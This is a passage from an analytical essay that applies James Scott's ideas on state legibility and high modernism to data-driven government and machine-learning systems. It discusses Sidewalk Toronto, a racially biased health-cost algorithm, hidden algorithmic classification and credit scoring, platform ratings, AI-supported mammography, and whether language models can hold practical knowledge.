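Fourcade and Gordon say that Scott's critique would not apply to Sidewalk Toronto, but they warn in their conclusion that a dataist state could bring "another high-modernist disaster". Both can be true because Scott criticised planners both for forcing the world to match too simple a picture and for setting the goals themselves, ignoring what local people knew. Adjustable streets might answer the first complaint, but technicians would still decide what to measure and what counted as a better street. Fourcade and Gordon say that both kinds of state place technocrats above citizens, and their warning concerns governments that mine data to meet goals technocrats have imposed.

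This is roughly how the Toronto project began. Goodman and Powles (2019), in *Urbanism Under Google*, found that the board of Waterfront Toronto, the public body in charge of the site, had only days to consider its first agreement with Sidewalk Labs. The partners published a short summary but kept the full text secret for nine and a half months, until the day another agreement replaced it. Bianca Wylie, a technology campaigner, told the city council that "the biggest issue is not privacy, it's governance". She asked when society had agreed to turn people's movements through public space into a commodity.

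The first complaint still partly applies. Failed Architecture's *The Deceptive Platform Utopianism of Google's Sidewalk Labs* points out that the flexible district depended on standardised infrastructure and modular buildings, which the company hoped to repeat in cities around the world. A design meant to work anywhere seems rather like Brasilia's.

"Inapplicable" is therefore too strong, and "disaster" may be too. Two of Scott's four conditions for disaster, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist, were missing in Toronto. The city had an elected council and campaigners who could object in public, and the company was free to give up.

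### Somebody chooses what to predict

A more basic problem is that categories can't simply emerge from data, because somebody has to choose what the system records and what it tries to predict. In a well-known case, American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

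Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them. If two equally ill patients cost $10,000 and $6,000 a year because the second can rarely see a doctor, even a perfect prediction of cost will rank the second patient lower. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

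Their finding concerned one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, and they later developed a fairer version. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for catching such errors early by comparing possible targets, such as total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The method needed the records of only 1,024 patients, but someone still has to suggest the targets.

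Fourcade and Gordon cite the health-cost study in a footnote, along with systems that measured police activity instead of crime, or bureaucratic decisions instead of harm to children. The study deserves more attention because it limits their main claim. The algorithm could use any number of details about a patient, but its designers had already reduced what it was predicting, her need for care, to a sum of money, much as Scott's foresters reduced a forest to saleable wood.

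### States that see through neural networks

In *Artificial intelligence and the state*, Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues (2025) apply Fourcade and Gordon's argument to neural networks, the technology behind most current AI. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. During training, software repeatedly compares the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The trained network may contain billions of weights and no rule that a person can read.

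Törnberg and colleagues expect governments to move from fixed variables such as age to patterns, from written rules to learned associations, and from surveys to sensors. They think this will make decisions harder to contest. People can argue about how the state uses race when race is a box on a form, but a network may use a combination of details that stands in for race without anyone naming it. Amazon once trained a system on past job applications with the applicants' gender removed, but the system inferred gender from subtle cues and rejected women.

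Törnberg and colleagues conclude from this that learned features cannot become the subject of politics, but the health-care case suggests otherwise. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias by comparing Black and White patients. They checked a new system with an old official category, the blunt kind that Scott distrusted. As long as someone keeps recording race and gender, people can still find out how a network treats them.

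It is also uncertain how far governments will get. Törnberg and colleagues offer their three shifts as hypotheses, and expect slow progress in most agencies. They cite a study of the Norwegian tax administration, where existing laws, working practices and data systems made AI hard to introduce. They expect the boldest uses of AI to be at borders and in policing, often on people with little power to object, and think a crisis could then spread these uses quickly. Diane Coyle (2022), an economist, is more doubtful about legibility itself, arguing that the growth of data has made it harder for the state to bring order to information. She notes that since the late 1950s officials have hoped that computers would give them a clear view of society. If she is right, a state can have far more data than Scott's officials had and still be unable to make sense of it.

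### Seeing like a citizen

As a remedy, Fourcade and Gordon propose that the state learn to "see like a citizen". They want it to identify problems from the point of view of the people affected, whether or not they are legally citizens, and to let them help decide what to measure and why. Citizen panels could make some regulatory decisions, and online tools could help residents get local problems onto the public agenda. Some digital services might become public utilities. They also want people to be able to reject a system altogether, as San Francisco did when it banned facial recognition, instead of only checking it for bias.

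This gives local knowledge a place in government again. Hayek thought that only prices could carry such knowledge over long distances, but Fourcade and Gordon reply that whether he was right depends on what other means of communication exist. They accept that their proposal may sound like wishful thinking, and that citizens will generally predict less well than data systems.

Participation can easily go wrong, as it did in Toronto. Sidewalk Labs held public roundtables that, Goodman and Powles write, resembled public hearings but lacked their accountability. A city council committee asked Waterfront Toronto to look into a representative residents' group to protect people's digital interests, but nothing had come of this by the time the company released its master plan. In Idaho, the people affected knew straight away that something was wrong, but they needed a lawyer and a federal court to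 find out what.

A government that asks millions of people for their views also has to sort and summarise the answers before it can act on them, so it must make opinions legible in Scott's sense and will lose some of what people meant. Fourcade and Gordon hope that new systems can combine citizens' voices into "a coherent democratic chorus", but they don't explain who would decide how to combine them.

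## High-tech modernism: hidden classification and what it does to feedback

Fourcade and Gordon wanted people to have more say in how the state sees them. In their 2023 paper, Farrell and Fourcade describe an obstacle to this: people cannot argue with a category they don't know they are in. Their term "high-tech modernism" refers to the use of machine-learning algorithms to organise social, economic and political life. Governments can practise it too, but most of the paper's examples are companies.

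### A bureaucracy and a market at once

Farrell and Fourcade argue that algorithms do the jobs of both bureaucracies and markets. A bureaucracy sorts people into categories and treats them accordingly, as when a pension office decides who counts as retired. A market allocates things and adjusts by itself as prices change. A video service classifies its viewers, uses the classification to decide what each of them sees, and updates the classification with every click.

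Bureaucracies treat everyone in a category alike, whereas algorithms, like markets, tend to rank people and make them compete. Farrell and Fourcade note that the companies that run the rankings try hard to avoid competition themselves.

Farrell and Fourcade mention two ways of building such a system. In supervised learning, people label a set of examples, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and the computer looks for a rule that reproduces the labels. In unsupervised learning, the computer groups similar unlabelled records into clusters, and it may be hard to say what the members of a cluster have in common. They don't return to the distinction, but it matters for accountability. Someone chose the labels in the supervised system, much as Scott's officials chose their categories, and critics can ask that person to defend them. Critics of an unsupervised system have no such person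 to ask about the clusters, because nobody chose them.

Their example of narrow, shifting categories is Netflix's "microcommunities". Netflix puts each subscriber into one of more than two thousand of these and matches the subscriber with some of its thousands of subgenres. Each choice of film can move the subscriber to a different microcommunity, and an odd enough set of choices might in principle create a new category.

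In *AI as social technology* (2026), Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi say that platforms now use "embeddings" where a state would use census categories. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a person or a thing. Suppose a service used only two numbers, one for action and one for romance. (Real systems use many more, and the numbers usually have no names.) The system scores each film for a viewer by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. For a viewer at (0.8, 0.1), a thriller at (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.74 and a love story at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.17, so the service offers her the thriller. If she searches for the love story anyway, the system might move her to (0.6, 0.5). The thriller then scores 0.64 and the love story 0.51. The system has reclassified her without asking her to fill in a form, and she probably doesn't know that it classifies her at all.

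### Answering back

The French peasants who did without windows to reduce their tax knew that the collector was counting windows. Scott had described quieter forms of evasion in an earlier book, *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), in which poor Malaysian rice farmers resist richer neighbours and officials by dragging their feet or pretending not to understand. Farrell and Fourcade use the book to correct the impression that high modernism was simply imposed from above.

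They also draw on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who called some classifications of people interactive. When people know about a classification and institutions act on it, it can change how they see themselves and behave. A man whom a benefits office classes as fit for work may accept this and look for a job. He may also appeal, or campaign with others to change the test. The office may then revise the test in response, which creates a feedback loop between the people classified and those who classify them.

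High-modernist officials often ignored people's responses. Authoritarian governments punished anything beyond passive resistance, and democratic ones tended not to listen to complaints that were inconvenient or came from marginalised groups. But people could at least see what they were complaining about.

When the category is hidden, a person's reaction still counts, but only as data. The system assigns her to a category, shows her something, records what she does and reclassifies her. If she clicks, the system treats the category as a good guess. She can't use a click to object to the sorting itself. Farrell and Fourcade call these classifications cybernetic, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's term for systems that correct themselves.

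Hacking's definition is a little wider than their use of it, because he also counts classifications known only to the people around the person classified. If software marks a pupil as weak and her teachers expect less of her, the label may change her even though she never hears of it. Hidden categories can therefore still shape people in Hacking's sense, but the people classified lose the chance to dispute them.

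### From redlined streets to phone batteries

The 2023 paper's main example is American credit. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged applicants by race or gender, or by stand-ins such as marital status. They also avoided lending in whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor and Black ones, a practice called redlining. Families who were denied a mortgage because of their address had neighbours with the same grievance, and they could protest together.

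Farrell and Fourcade say that scoring individuals for risk grew quickly only after the law had banned this kind of discrimination. A history of credit reporting in Financial History (2017) attributes much of the growth to computers. During the 1970s and 1980s, a handful of computerised bureaus bought out hundreds of small local ones, which made statistical scoring possible. The two explanations are compatible, since the law gave lenders a reason to change their methods and the bureaus provided the means. The scores later spread into mortgages, and Poon's *From new deal institutions to capital markets* (2009) connects them with the rise of subprime lending.

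When a refusal is based on a score, it is tied to the individual. Two neighbours may have low scores for different reasons, and neither can point to a rule that mentions their street. Racial disparities are harder to see, but they can continue because past disadvantage affects the records used to calculate the score.

Farrell and Fourcade overstate the contrast with redlining when they write that anyone who looked at a map could see it. Residents often suspected redlining before they could prove it. It became easier to see partly because Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act in 1975, which made lenders report where they were granting mortgages. A similar law could expose more of how algorithms classify people.

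In the last stage of the story, lenders use machine learning to find much weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. The paper presents this as an American development, but its source is a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who describes a lender in China called Smart Finance. The company lent on the basis of smartphone data without asking for collateral or a credit report, according to a review of the book in Asia Times (*How China caught up to Silicon Valley in AI*, 2018). China Daily (2017) reported that the company claimed to have found over 1,200 "weak features" that reliably went with repayment, and that Lee's own fund had invested in it. The company's chief executive also said that traditional lenders dominated the American market and left mostly high-risk customers to newcomers. The battery example shows what a lender can do, but it is little evidence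 of how most Americans get credit.

The battery example does show why hidden feedback is hard to fight. If borrowers learned about the signal, they could keep their phones charged. Once enough did so, battery level would no longer separate good payers from bad ones, and the next version of the model would use a different signal. French peasants, by contrast, could expect their tax to stay based on the number of windows.

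### A score that freelancers could not work out

People know about many of the ratings that algorithms give them, so it is too strong to say, as Farrell and Fourcade do, that they are assigned to categories "unwittingly". For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Hatim Rahman spent over three years studying freelancers on an online labour platform that rated them with a secret algorithm. Rahman found that some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others cut back what they did on the platform. Their response depended on how well they were doing, how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had fallen.

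The freelancers knew they were being classified and reacted to it, as Hacking would expect. But they could never check whether anything they tried had worked, and Rahman called their behaviour "superstitious reactivity" in his dissertation, *Invisible cages* (2019). A Netflix viewer may not know that her microcommunity exists, whereas a freelancer knows his score but not the criteria behind it. He can therefore resent the score, and leave if he has other work, but he can't show that the platform has misjudged him. The feedback argument is more convincing as a claim about hidden criteria than about hidden categories.

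Hidden or baffling criteria also existed before computers. Farrell and Shalizi retell a case from William Cronon's history of nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers at these grades and could then mix poor grain with just enough good grain to move the whole load into a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to organise against a system that looked technical and was hard to explain. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble describing what AI is doing to them.

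People can still contest such systems with expert help, as the Idaho plaintiffs did. The 2023 paper allows for this in its claim that human feedback now usually has to go through specialists. That is a loss for anyone without a lawyer or a statistician, and it makes disclosure rules more important. Rahman argued in *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021) that fairer conditions would take a combined, sustained effort. The European proposal that Farrell and Fourcade cited became law in 2024 as the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and managing workers among the Act's high-risk uses. The rules for high-risk uses will apply only from 2 December 2027, under the timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

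### Experts, crowds and firms

Scott's high modernists said openly that they knew better than the public, whereas technology companies prefer to say that they let the public decide. By their account, the algorithm just adds up likes, clicks and comments to determine what rises to the top. Farrell and Fourcade compare this claim to Hayek's defence of the market, with a search engine replacing the price system as a neutral way to use scattered knowledge.

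They reply that the hierarchy is still there but harder to see. A company chooses its algorithm's objective function, the quantity the algorithm is set to maximise. Social media companies choose "engagement", which keeps people scrolling past advertisements, while Amazon gives more weight to sales. Millions of users may help decide which video comes first, but they did not choose to have videos ranked by how long they hold people's attention.

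This changes the political problem Scott described, in which planners ignored what people wanted. A platform records in great detail what people do and presents the result as what they wanted, so a user who dislikes her feed seems to be complaining about her own choices. The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff worries that companies manipulate people's desires. Farrell and Fourcade think such manipulation may or may not work. They worry more that people will come to see the system as an open buffet of opinion and defend it as part of their freedom. They don't test this interpretation.

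They also describe a struggle between two elites. Coders claim to speak for the crowd, while doctors, judges and other professionals rely on their training, and both sides have their own interests. One example is algorithms that "purport to read X-rays better than radiologists".

A Swedish trial now provides much better evidence of how this works in practice. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. Two radiologists read each scan in the standard kind, while in the other an AI system decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two and helped them spot possible cancers. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and both methods correctly cleared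 98.5 per cent of healthy women. Between screenings, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial did show that screening with AI was no worse on this measure. An earlier analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

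A radiologist still read every scan in the trial, so it didn't test AI against radiologists. It fits part of the 2023 argument, because software decided how much expert attention each woman's scan received. But it fits the picture of rival elites badly, because medical researchers ran the trial. They judged the system by whether it found cancer, which doctors can confirm by other means. A social media company that maximises engagement has no comparable check on whether its users are better off.

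### Can a language model have metis?

Scott also argued that plans failed because they neglected metis, or practical knowledge. If machine learning can pick up some of this knowledge, his argument is weaker. Farrell raised this possibility in *High Modernism made our world* (2024), an essay written days after Scott's death. The two had exchanged emails, but Farrell never asked what Scott thought of people applying his ideas to technology.

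In the essay, Farrell contrasts metis with what Scott called techne, knowledge that people can state as hard-and-fast rules. Soviet planners relied on techne, and Farrell sees the same faith in it behind Facebook's early ambition to connect everyone. He concludes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "are not *techne*, even if they are not *metis* either". They simplify the text they learn from, but the result is nothing like a rule. Farrell leaves open whether they will ease the problems Scott described or make them worse.

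Unlike an almanac, a language model can adjust its advice to the slope, the soil and the state of the oak leaves in Scott's corn example. But the farmer has to notice these things and mention them, and noticing is much of the skill. Developers also train models by trial and error, which is closer to practice than training on text is, but it works best on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result.

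*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) traces the philosophical dispute about machines and unspoken knowledge back to Hubert Dreyfus. In 1972, Dreyfus argued that AI built from symbols and rules would fail because skill depends on having a body and being in a situation. The sociologist Harry Collins later argued that some knowledge exists only in the life of a community, and in 2018 he said that deep learning did not acquire it either.

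On the other side, Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that these models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Roughly, a model's inner states must have a structure and a describable meaning, and the same inner state must help produce every answer that depends on the same piece of knowledge. Davies had said neural networks could not meet these conditions. But Budding's conclusion doesn't settle whether a model can have a harbour pilot's skill, because a model could meet the conditions when what it knows is a fact anyone can write down, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

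*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) is closer to Scott's concerns. It describes using language models to find patterns in what experts do, including some the experts can't explain, and to write them out as steps for novices. If this works widely, some metis can become techne after all. That would help apprentices and preserve skills that might otherwise die with the people who have them. It would also help employers who wanted to depend less on skilled workers. Caterpillar, for example, would have had less to fear from a work-to-rule if it had recorded its workers' shortcuts.

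Farrell's later work treats language models as another way of simplifying society. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models are best understood as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated. In a talk the same year, *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell compared what these models do for culture with what markets do for the economy and bureaucracies do for society.

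Farrell and Shalizi point out a limit to the 2023 theory. The quick self-correction that Farrell and Fourcade describe fits the models behind advertising and social media feeds well, because companies can update those models cheaply and often. The largest language models are expensive to train, and companies replace them only at intervals. Developers can change a model's hidden instructions much faster, but its underlying summary of human writing stays the same until the next training run.

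People will adapt to these models too. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if senior officials in China judge their juniors by reports from a language model, the juniors will write documents designed to get them favourable reports, much as they now massage economic statistics. They also draw on a 2024 essay by Fourcade and Farrell about language models and ritual. The models are very good at the ceremonial side of office work, such as explaining how a department's activities serve the organisation's goals.

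Farrell and Shalizi are more doubtful about unusual cases. Designers train statistical models to do well on average, which can make them worse on rare cases. Scott defined metis as skill at tasks that are similar but rarely identical, so this weakness would matter a good deal. They cite Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who argued in 2019 that an official can use a strange case to rethink what a policy means, whereas an algorithm applies its existing boundary, sometimes with great confidence. The contrast is somewhat generous to officials, since plenty of them just apply the rule. A language model can also discuss why a case is strange, which the systems of 2019 could not.

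The same weakness could affect the citizen participation that Fourcade and Gordon hoped for. Governments can use language models to summarise thousands of public comments, but the political scientist Daniel Berliner warned in 2024 that such summaries capture common themes well but tend to miss the rare comment containing information new to officials. Models have improved since then, and an agency could test its own by adding a few unusual comments and checking whether they appear in the summary.
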